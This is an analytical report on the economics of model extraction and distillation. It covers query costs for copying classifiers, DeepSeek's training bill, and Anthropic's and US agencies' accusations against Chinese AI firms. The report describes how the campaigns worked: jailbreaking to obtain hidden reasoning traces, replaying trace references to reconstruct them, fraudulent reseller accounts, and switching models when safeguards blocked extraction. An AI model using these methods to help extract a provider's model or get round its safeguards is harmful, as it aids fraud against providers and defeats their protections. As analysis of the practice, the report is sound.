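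Paid annotators could label all 60,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 set for $2,000 through Google or $2,400 through Amazon, and collecting the pictures from the internet costs almost nothing. One well-known copying method needs no real pictures because a program generates its queries, but it sends 20 million of them. It would cost less than labelling through Amazon only if each answer cost less than $0.00012.

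Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018) found in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* that image services charged about $1 to $10 per 1,000 queries. At those rates, 20 million answers would cost between $20,000 and $200,000. A few services were cheaper. Correia-Silva and colleagues paid Microsoft roughly $0.0001 per picture, which would reduce the bill to $2,000. At that price, the imitator would save $400 before paying for computing.

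Copying looks like a better deal for an imitator with suitable pictures, because it needs far fewer answers. Shafran and colleagues tested copies trained on random portions of the provider's own pictures. The table combines their accuracy figures with Amazon's annotation price of 4 cents and Lee and colleagues' range of query prices.

| Pictures | Cost of annotators | Cost of queries | Accuracy |
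|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $200 | $5–50 | 79.2% |
| 25,000 | $1,000 | $25–250 | 92.1% |
| 50,000 (the whole training set) | $2,000 | $50–500 | 95.5% (the original) |

Copying is cheaper in every row, but it saves at most $1,950, less than a week's pay for one of the engineers in Sun and colleagues' estimate.

Training on the provider's answers also gave the copy little advantage over training on ordinary labels. Shafran and colleagues trained copies on the provider's full list of probabilities, on its top label alone and on the correct labels that came with the pictures. The results were nearly the same, and no copy learned noticeably faster. Full probabilities helped only when the imitator had few suitable pictures and relied on very different ones.

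This seems to conflict with the experiments in which Correia-Silva and colleagues copied models using unrelated photographs. Shafran and colleagues agree that unrelated queries can work, especially for an imitator with little suitable data, but argue that this depends on how the provider's model happens to behave outside its normal range. Suppose a straight line through the origin separates two classes, and customers only care about one stretch of it. If the line continues unchanged beyond that stretch, two queries anywhere are enough to find it. If the boundary bends at each end of the stretch, finding all of it takes at least six queries, and with further bends it takes ten. An imitator who doesn't know which stretch matters has to pay for all the queries.

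To test the argument, the researchers built models that gave plausible but false answers when the original model had low confidence in its answer. Extra unrelated queries then helped much less, and sometimes made the copy worse. The effect was weaker for a language task, where Wikipedia sentences and strings of random words were similar enough to the real inputs to get true answers.

This experiment shows that a provider could make unrelated data nearly useless to an imitator. It doesn't show that the commercial services did so, and unrelated or loosely related pictures were good enough against Microsoft's emotion service and others. The price comparison is the stronger part of the objection because it holds even if the provider does nothing. It is weakest where labels are expensive. Shafran and colleagues accept that medical data may be an exception. Language models may be another, since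 a "label" can be a long answer that a lawyer or programmer would otherwise have to write.

Lee and colleagues also regard real data as the imitator's scarcest resource, and give medical records and employees' faces as examples. When they sent images of random noise to a model that recognises handwritten digits, it put most of them in the same class, and the copy was no better than guessing.

### Choosing which questions to pay for

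The imitator can reduce its bill by choosing queries carefully. Machine-learning researchers developed this idea, called *active learning*, for use with human annotators. A developer might have a million unlabelled pictures but only enough money to label ten thousand. The developer trains a first model on a few labelled pictures, pays someone to label the pictures that model is least certain about, and repeats the process. An imitator does the same but gets its labels from the provider's model. Yu and colleagues describe their method this way.

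For example, suppose a bank's model flags every payment above some limit between $0 and $1,000. Someone who asks about randomly chosen payments may need hundreds of answers to find the limit to within a dollar. Someone who asks about $500 first, then $250 or $750 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range, needs only ten. These numbers are the same whether the answers come from the bank's model or from a bank employee.

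Active learning therefore reduces the number of labels needed from either the service or human annotators, so needing fewer queries is not by itself a reason to copy. An imitator who needs only 3,000 answers should compare the query fee with the price of 3,000 human labels. Shafran and colleagues instead compare 3,000 answers with the $2,400 cost of labelling the full set, and conclude that copying would be worthwhile at up to $0.80 per answer. But annotators would label those 3,000 pictures for $120, or 4 cents each, and training on their labels would work about as well.

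When a picture has been altered to sit on a boundary between classes, a person will usually still recognise the object, but the provider's model may not. Lee and colleagues found that one way of altering pictures led the provider's model to misclassify them, so the copy learned wrong answers. Yu and colleagues' alterations improved the copy's accuracy on all four services, although the advantage shrank as the number of queries grew.

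### The bill for copying a language model

The best-known early figures for the cost of imitating a language model came from Stanford in March 2023. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started with 175 requests and answers written by people, then paid less than $500 to have OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 more in the same style. They used these to train the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, which Meta had just released to researchers. The training took three hours on eight graphics chips and cost less than $100.

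In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and OpenAI's model 89 times. The students warned that their comparison was limited in scale and variety, and they found that Alpaca invented facts more often than OpenAI's model. Gudibande and colleagues later showed how misleading such comparisons can be.

The $600 paid for adapting LLaMA, while Meta had paid for the training that gave the model nearly all its knowledge. The bill was also low partly because the team could not sell the result. Meta licensed LLaMA for non-commercial use, and OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its answers to develop competing models. The team soon closed its free online demonstration, partly because of the cost of running it.

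More recent students, such as the smaller models DeepSeek trained on R1's traces, have learned to reason at a similarly low training cost. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) estimates that a set of the same size, used to train R1 itself, contained about 6.4 billion tokens, and that the computing cost of training on it was negligible. An outsider would have paid about $14,000 for that much text at R1's price of $2.20 per million tokens, or $384,000 at the $60 OpenAI then charged for its rival, o1. OpenAI did not sell o1's full traces, so a customer could only have bought its answers.

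Developers can also train small models at low cost when they own the teacher. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes three small models trained on the outputs of a larger model from the same developers. Training them took two to ten times less computing than training comparable small models from scratch. The students learned from the teacher's scores for every possible next word, which language-model APIs do not normally return, so an imitator would probably save less.

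The two largest campaigns in Anthropic's 2026 complaint, which it attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot, were far bigger than any of these experiments. Lambert estimated in Interconnects that together they produced 150–400 billion tokens, if each exchange with Claude ran to 10,000–25,000 tokens. He did not estimate the cost, and neither company has published what it paid. The table shows what that many tokens would cost at the early-2025 prices of R1 and o1, and at an assumed price between them.

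| Price per million tokens | 150 billion tokens | 400 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $2.20 | $0.3 million | $0.9 million |
| $25 | $3.75 million | $10 million |
| $60 | $9 million | $24 million |

The range of $3.75 million to $10 million is probably high for a price of $25, because providers usually charge much less for text the customer sends than for text the model writes, and Lambert's token count doesn't separate the two. The imitator can also avoid list prices. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) report in their September advisory on distillation that Chinese developers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams.

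Even $10 million would be 7% of what MiniMax spent on research and training computing in the first nine months of 2025. It is harder to judge what similar material would have cost to produce without Claude. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, an openly documented American language model, recalls that the team used millions of hours of chip time to generate training text with other models. At a dollar or two an hour, that comes to several million dollars, about the same as the estimated bill for the Claude campaigns.

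On these figures, an API may not save much on the cost of generating text. Lambert thinks its main advantage is that the customer needs no chips of its own. A company can pay per answer instead of committing to a large cluster, and a Chinese company that cannot buy enough advanced chips can in effect rent time on American ones. The provider's answers may also be better than any the imitator could generate with its own models.

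The imitator must also allow for the risk of losing access. It keeps the answers it has already saved, so a ban rarely wastes everything, but a ban may leave a dataset half finished and delay the model that depends on it. The American agencies describe companies that spread their queries over several routes, switched automatically when a provider blocked one, and checked whether the answers had become worse. The published estimates leave out the pay of the people who build and run such systems.

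### What the imitator must still compute

An imitator that buys another model's answers must still pay for any reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Lambert points out that generating these attempts takes most of the computing, and that another model's answers cannot replace them. He therefore expected distillation to matter less as developers came to rely more on reinforcement learning.

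Epoch AI's reconstruction of R1's training shows how much text this can involve. The first phase of reinforcement learning had about 8,000 steps. If each step used 1,024 questions with 64 attempts at each, and an attempt averaged 4,000 tokens, then

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

This is five to fourteen times Lambert's estimate for the two Claude campaigns. At $25 per million, 2.1 trillion tokens would cost over $50 million. DeepSeek could generate them far more cheaply on its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that all the training to turn DeepSeek's general model V3 into R1 cost about $1 million. Epoch AI guessed the number of questions per step from DeepSeek's earlier work, so the real total could easily be half as large.

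Reinforcement learning for MiniMax's M1 model cost a similar amount, $0.53 million for three weeks on 512 chips, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). These are the costs of single runs in 2025, and they are small compared with the cost of training a large model from scratch. They don't include failed attempts or the tasks the model practises on. The imitator can use the provider's model to help write and mark those tasks, which can reduce their cost but not eliminate it.

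Experiments add to the cost even when the data is free. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the developers chose the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the parameters, for the stage in which their model learned from sample answers. They tried four values, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, which comes to about $74,000 at their price of $2 per chip-hour. Imitators have to run similar tests, and perhaps more of them, because, according to Lambert, adding a stronger model's answers to the training data sometimes makes the student worse for reasons that are hard to predict.

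An imitator of a language model also needs a capable model to start from. It can train one itself or download an open-weight model, whose developer has already paid for the most expensive training run. Starting from open weights is a large part of why Alpaca and the later reasoning students were so cheap. Developers who never query a rival's model can make the same saving.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

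The best-known dispute over these costs concerns DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
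| Training on sample answers and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.01 million |

The computing that the number describes is plausible, though many people doubted the number when V3 and R1 became famous. Epoch AI recalculated the computing from the size of the model and the amount of text, and found that DeepSeek had, if anything, used more chip time than necessary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training costs to estimate about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million.

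The argument is mostly about what the number leaves out. DeepSeek acknowledges in its report that it excludes earlier research and trial runs. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, compared the figure to quoting one item from a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. But not all of this should be charged to V3, because DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and they also used them for trading and for answering customers.

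Denain and Wu's estimates allow a figure between the two. They found that three other developers used about 10% to 23% of their research computing for final runs. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, its $5.6 million run implies a total of roughly $25 million to $58 million for computing, before salaries. This is only an extrapolation from other companies, but it gives a better idea of what a competitor would have to spend to repeat the work.

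The American agencies have a different objection, that the $5.6 million is "misleading" because it omits the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation. DeepSeek's own accounts allow an upper estimate of that cost for the last stage of training V3. At the speed of the main run, the last stage's 5,000 chip-hours could process about 28 billion tokens. If DeepSeek had bought them all at $25 per million, it would have paid about $0.7 million, raising the total to $6.3 million. This estimate excludes any text written by other companies' models in the 14.8 trillion tokens of the main run, and DeepSeek has not published enough for outsiders to estimate how much there was.

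The original $5.6 million figure also doesn't fit well with the agencies' list of the models that DeepSeek copied for V3 and R1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o existed when DeepSeek trained V3, but most of the others, including Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out later. DeepSeek could have used them for the updated versions of V3 and R1 that it released during 2025, but the figure covers only the first V3.

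Imitation therefore explains little of why the main run was cheap. Epoch AI credits improvements in model design, noting that Meta had used about twice as much computing on Llama 3 70B, an earlier model with clearly lower scores. Coming later also helped. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by three quarters each year. At that rate, a run that cost $40 million would cost $10 million a year later, even for a developer that had never used anyone else's answers.

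## How much of rivals' progress has come from imitation?

Only a provider can see who is querying its model, so most of the evidence about commercial imitation comes from companies that want governments to stop it. These companies have published totals and descriptions, but not the account records behind them. The accused companies know what they trained on but have disclosed very little. The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is therefore fairly detailed on how often Chinese companies queried American models, but much less so on what they gained from it.

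### What the providers reported

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of taking reasoning traces that OpenAI's API normally kept hidden. According to Lambert in Interconnects, the alleged method was jailbreaking, or prompting a model to break its own rules. The national security law site Just Security reported that in February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare, a similar site. That is few compared with the later cases, but the number of queries is a poor measure of how much the copier gains. In the s1 experiment, a thousand well-chosen traces were enough to double a capable model's score on competition mathematics.

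That month Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based these attributions on internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and reports from other firms that had seen the same actors. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its queries to it within 24 hours.

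These claims are specific, and a false one would embarrass Anthropic, but outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic competes with the companies it named and supports limits on exports of advanced chips to China. In the same post, it argued that rapid Chinese progress had made those limits look ineffective, but that a significant part of the progress came from American models. That argument depends on how much the Chinese companies learned from those models, which cannot be determined from the number of exchanges.

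In June Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models, of a larger campaign. Anthropic's letter to two senators, seen by Reuters, put it at 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). In September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusations to seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five. The daily averages in the table are each total divided by the length of its period.

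| Company | February count | September count | Period of September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May–July 2026 | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May–July 2026 | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu in China) | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 |
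| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total | – | – |
| SenseTime | – | no total | – | – |

The June figure for Alibaba overlaps with the September one, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If both are right, Alibaba made more than 120 million of its exchanges in the eight weeks after 5 June. Either it greatly increased its use of Claude around the time Anthropic complained, or Anthropic later traced more accounts to it.

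Alibaba's exchanges would total 1.5–3.8 trillion tokens at Lambert's estimate of 10,000–25,000 tokens each, about as much text as Epoch AI estimated for the first phase of R1's reinforcement learning. That total probably overstates how much text Alibaba could learn from, because a programming agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one task and often resends earlier text each time. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering, including work on its own training systems, and Anthropic did not say how many of the exchanges became training data.

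### How the companies got access

Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Imitators therefore go through resellers known as "transfer stations". A reseller opens thousands of accounts using false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys, then spreads its customers' queries across them. When the provider closes one account, the reseller switches to another. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed imitators' queries with those of unrelated customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI also describe imitators gaining access through cloud companies, through services that offer many models and hide who sent each query, and through shared premium subscriptions, which cut the imitators' costs.

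An imitator can also get Claude's answers without sending any queries. Some resellers save and sell their customers' conversations, and according to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such conversations. Anthropic also accused MiniMax of setting up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which Anthropic took as evidence that it was meant to collect conversations.

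The September report's most unusual allegation is that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as coming from their own models. In ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. DeepSeek picked out customers who used its models through certain programming tools. Anthropic says both companies saved answers for training. One DeepSeek customer's requests contained working login details for a Russian government database, which the customer presumably did not intend to share with an American company.

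If this is true, some of the ability that customers saw in Kimi or DeepSeek was Claude's. Tests on downloaded copies of the models would not have this problem, because the weights run on the tester's own computers. Xiaomi, by contrast, allegedly answered customers with its own model, then replayed the saved conversations through Claude to produce better training examples.

The campaigns mostly targeted Claude's reasoning traces. Claude's API does not return the raw trace, only a reference that lets Anthropic retrieve it later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that told Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer. Z.ai replayed captured traces through Claude to clean them up, and also used Claude to judge its own models' answers.

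### Is imitation the "core" of Chinese AI development?

On 8 September 2026 the three American agencies named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They also judged that the Chinese government probably knew about it, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

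This reasoning is weak because a company can go to great lengths to get something that improves its models only a little. The agencies put the scale at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. Lambert's team trained Olmo 3 on 20 billion tokens of sample answers, and he thought ten times as much would be reasonable. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how large a part distillation plays in Chinese AI as a whole.

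Some of the advisory's details are also inconsistent. It lists twelve models as sources for V3 and R1, including some newer than the original releases of both. Later versions of V3 and R1 may explain some of these, but not all. The agencies date the copying to "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. None of the three can have contributed to any version of R1, which DeepSeek last updated in May.

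The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence. Training on its answers needs no fraudulent account.

The agencies also wrote that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's senior technology official, had made the same accusation on 22 July, six days after K3 came out. Johnson (2026) noted in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that he did not explain how the government knew. Moonshot described K3 as behind Fable 5 overall but close to the best models.

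Moonshot had little time to use Fable 5's answers in training K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later new American restrictions led it to switch the model off worldwide for a while. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so Moonshot must have done most of the training before Fable existed, and Fable's answers could have affected only the last stages. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model shows that such late use is possible. But Anthropic reported only one distillation case involving Fable, an attempt by Z.ai, which gave up because Fable's safeguards got in the way. Anthropic's account of Moonshot mostly concerns the older Opus models. Moonshot might have bought Fable conversations from a reseller, but the published evidence does not establish it. At the end of September OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot.

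Evidence from Chinese sources does not depend on the accusers' records. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for a story that AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 examples. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described using GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate AI agents on programming problems.

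These papers show that distillation from American models is a routine technique in China. They cover particular skills and mostly smaller models, so they don't show that the companies' best models depend on it. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

Reuters's sources disagreed about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. A US official said Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason those models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a measurement.

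### Denials and doubts

The Chinese government has denied the accusations several times. In July, its Commerce Ministry argued in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the very short interval between American and Chinese releases counts against them. This argument has some force against the claim that a company built a whole model by imitation in a few weeks, but much less against the claim that a company collected answers for months or used a new model's answers only at the end of training.

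In September China's Ministry of Commerce said that American companies' own reports disclose heavy distillation from Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). In at least one clear case, Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). But Moonshot publishes its Kimi models for anyone to download, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

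The ministry's replies do not address the specific claims. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that neither the government nor, as far as is publicly known, the companies had answered the agencies' account of routes and shared subscriptions. In June, Alibaba gave no comment even to the state newspaper Global Times for its article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In the same article, Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, said that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusations were meant to hold China back. Anthropic accused SenseTime less than three months later. Chinese officials went a little further in private talks in Chengdu in July, telling American officials that they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to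 theft of intellectual property, but they made no commitments.

The companies' silence is weak evidence either way, because admitting to using fraudulent accounts could expose them to sanctions or lawsuits, and a detailed denial would reveal how they train their models.

American companies also copy one another. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, testified in his 2026 case against OpenAI that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) cites this as evidence that the practice is ordinary. Musk's admission about xAI carries weight because it was against his own interest, but his statement about other companies does not, since it made xAI's conduct look normal and he had no inside knowledge of most rivals. If he is right, though, American companies also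 owe some of their progress to copying, and a comparison between American and Chinese models would understate the effect of imitation.

Sokhansanj, a legal researcher, also doubts that imitation explains the strength of the best Chinese models. In Anthropic's February figures, DeepSeek had made far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet it was among China's strongest developers. The September figures have weakened this argument, because DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges in 14 days of July as Anthropic had found in February. They don't refute it, since DeepSeek had already released R1 and V4 by then. The larger problem is that the February count covered only the Claude accounts Anthropic had detected, and OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of copying its models a year earlier.

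Lambert, who knows the technical work best among these critics, called the benefits "very jagged", meaning that a company with no training system of its own for some skill can improve quickly by copying the leading model, but may gain little or even get worse in other areas. He thought the most useful thing to copy from Claude in early 2026 was its skill at long tasks with many steps, and that this advantage would fade as other models caught up. He also wrote that much distillation is dull work that several models can do, such as cleaning and refining data the developer already has.

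From the February figures, Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make a noticeable difference to its next model, and guessed that a small team was responsible. He thought MiniMax's and Moonshot's exchanges could meaningfully improve the later stages of training but were not crucial. At his estimate of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July would total 120–300 billion tokens, close to his figure for MiniMax and Moonshot together. His judgement of DeepSeek therefore no longer holds, though his wider argument about reinforcement learning still does. Lambert builds open models, and tighter rules on training with other companies' answers would make that harder.

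### The missing comparison

Answering this question requires an experiment that none of the companies has published. A developer would make two copies of one base model and train the first on the harvested answers. It would train the second for the same number of steps on material it could have produced without the provider, such as answers from its own model or an open-weight model. The difference between their scores on the same tests would measure what the harvested answers contributed. The developer could also find out how much extra work the second copy needed to catch up.

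The second copy matters because imitators nearly always have other sources. In Jagielski and colleagues' ImageNet test, for example, the provider's answers added only about half a percentage point to the same network's accuracy with free labels. If a coding model was trained on Claude's answers, those answers might be much better than the alternatives, or the developer might have been able to get most of the improvement from a good open-weight model.

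Anthropic reported in September that, in its own experiments, distillation could produce "significant uplift" in programming, reasoning and long tasks with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the answers contained little about those subjects. The report gives no scores for these experiments and doesn't describe what the distilled models were compared with, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from Claude in particular. Even with those details, the experiments would show only what a company could gain, because the actual gain would depend on how well Alibaba or Moonshot used the data.

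Sokhansanj proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, should study how much rivals have gained from imitation, and whether open-weight models already available could provide the same gains. The center could not repeat a Chinese company's training exactly, because it would not have the company's data or methods. But if a provider cooperated, the center could train an open-weight Chinese model with and without that provider's answers, which would at least give an estimate of how much the answers help.

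Blocking a company's access to a model might also show how much it relies on imitation. In April 2026, when the White House accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, Kratsios argued that the resulting abilities might not last as providers got better at stopping it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, companies that depend on imitation should fall behind after a provider shuts them out. The result would be hard to interpret, because a company that loses one model can turn to another. When Fable's safeguards frustrated Z.ai, its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model.

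## What does cheap imitation do to prices and investment?

A provider loses customers to a rival's near-equivalent model whether or not the rival copied it. Copying matters economically because it can let the rival release the model sooner and sell it for less.

Training is a *fixed cost*, which does not grow with the number of customers, and each answer adds a small *marginal cost*, mostly for computing. While nobody else sells anything as good, the provider can charge well above the marginal cost and use the difference, its *margin*, to pay back the training. Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 on the computing. If a rival with the same running costs offers an equally good model at $9, customers will move unless the provider cuts its price. Each company has a reason to keep undercutting the other until the price is close to $4. Customers then pay less, but neither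 company earns much towards its training costs.

The money a company has already spent doesn't affect how low it will set its price, because refusing a sale won't bring the money back. But the upfront cost does affect which companies enter the market. A rival that expects to earn $1 per million tokens would be unlikely to spend $1 billion to enter, but it might spend $50 million on a model trained partly on the provider's answers.

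Prices fall more slowly because models are never identical. In *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Martens (2025) expects developers to keep a mark-up where customers care about differences in quality and to lose it where the differences are minor. He adds that some developers may sell below cost to gain market share.

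### Recovering the cost of training

A provider gets its investment back if

monthly margin × lead time + later margin ≥ fixed cost

The lead time is the number of months before a near-equivalent arrives, and the later margin is everything the model earns after that.

A hypothetical model costs $1 billion to develop and earns a margin of $200 million a month, so it would break even after five months. If a near-equivalent model arrives after three months, the provider has earned $600 million and still has $400 million to recover. If competition then cuts the margin to $50 million a month, recovering the rest takes another eight months, and by then the provider has probably replaced the model with a newer one.

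Only the part of the provider's lead that copying removes counts toward the loss from copying. If rivals would have caught up in four months anyway and copying lets them do it in three, the provider earns $50 million instead of $200 million in the fourth month, so copying costs it $150 million.

The result also depends on which costs are counted as fixed. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train. They put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at over $13 billion and the cost of answering ChatGPT users at perhaps $5 billion. That leaves about $670 million a month, enough to pay for the training run in six or seven weeks. But at the same rate, it would take more than seven months to cover the $5 billion that Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, not counting salaries.

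Anthropic's projected accounts for 2025 looked worse. Revenue would exceed the cost of answering queries by $150 million a month, so covering that year's research and training computing would take 27 months. Growth then improved its position, and in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue exceeded its computing bill by $6 billion.

### Would a higher price stop an imitator?

Raising the API price to make copying more expensive could drive away ordinary customers, who pay every month and can go elsewhere, whereas an imitator buys its answers only once.

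Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 at $2 per million tokens for text the customer sends and $10 for text the model writes, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A business that sends 10 billion tokens a month and gets 1 billion back would pay $30,000 for Kimi and $60,000 for Opus. If Anthropic doubled its price, the Opus bill would be $120,000, and the business could save $90,000 a month by switching to Kimi.

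An imitator that wants 100 billion tokens of Opus's answers would pay $2 million at the current price and $4 million at double that. If the answers save it $20 million of its own development work, it will keep buying until the price reaches $200 per million tokens, ten times the current price. Most ordinary customers would stop buying at a much lower price.

A higher price can encourage copying. Tramèr and colleagues considered a customer who copies a model to avoid paying for future predictions. At Google's minimum price in 2016, 10 million predictions cost $5,000, while the 10,000 queries needed to train a copy might cost $5. If Google doubled its price, copying would save the customer nearly $10,000 instead of nearly $5,000.

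Higher prices deter imitators better when they can get the same labels elsewhere. In the picture-labelling case, annotators charged 4 cents per picture, so an imitator would turn to them once the API cost more than that. But image services charged only 0.1 to 1 cent, so they would have had to raise their prices 4- to 40-fold to reach that point.

Subscriptions weaken the deterrent further, because subscribers pay nothing extra for each query within their usage limits. Suppose a $200 monthly subscription allows as much use as $2,000 would buy through the API. An imitator that fully uses a thousand subscriptions pays $200,000 a month for answers worth $2 million at API prices, and raising the API price does not affect it. Volume discounts also weaken the deterrent, because they give the biggest buyers, including large imitators, the lowest price per answer.

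Some users pay even less. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) examined 513 public software projects that turn free access to language models, such as trials and promotional credits, into unauthorised APIs. The projects drew on 64 services, and 93% of the projects dated from 2026. The study shows that the list price is a poor guide to what a heavy user pays, though it covers free use in general and doesn't show that imitators rely on these projects.

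Martens suggests the opposite of a volume discount, with higher prices for longer extractions of data. But many of the provider's best customers, especially those running programming agents, send huge numbers of queries and would pay more. An imitator could also avoid the surcharge by dividing its queries among accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, and a surcharge starting at that level would fall on many ordinary users.

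### How long does the lead last?

Nobody publishes a provider's lead time. The best substitute is the lag between a closed model and the first open-weight model to match it, because anyone can run that model and sell access to it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat each major open-weight model's score to when that open-weight model became available for download. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

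Other estimates are longer. The last column of the table shows how much the hypothetical provider, which needs $1 billion, would have earned by then at $200 million a month.

| Estimate | Lag | Margin earned |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | 64 days | $0.42 billion |
| Raschka, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | $0.61 billion |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months | $0.8 billion |
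| Mozilla, from the length of task a model can finish | 4.4 months | $0.88 billion |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months | $0.8–1.2 billion |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months | $1.6–2 billion |

The provider falls well short of breaking even on Raschka's figures but makes a large profit in the last row. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 tests, calls a test private if its questions are not publicly accessible. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to what customers will find. But a rival can take some of a model's business without matching it at everything. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60% of the price.

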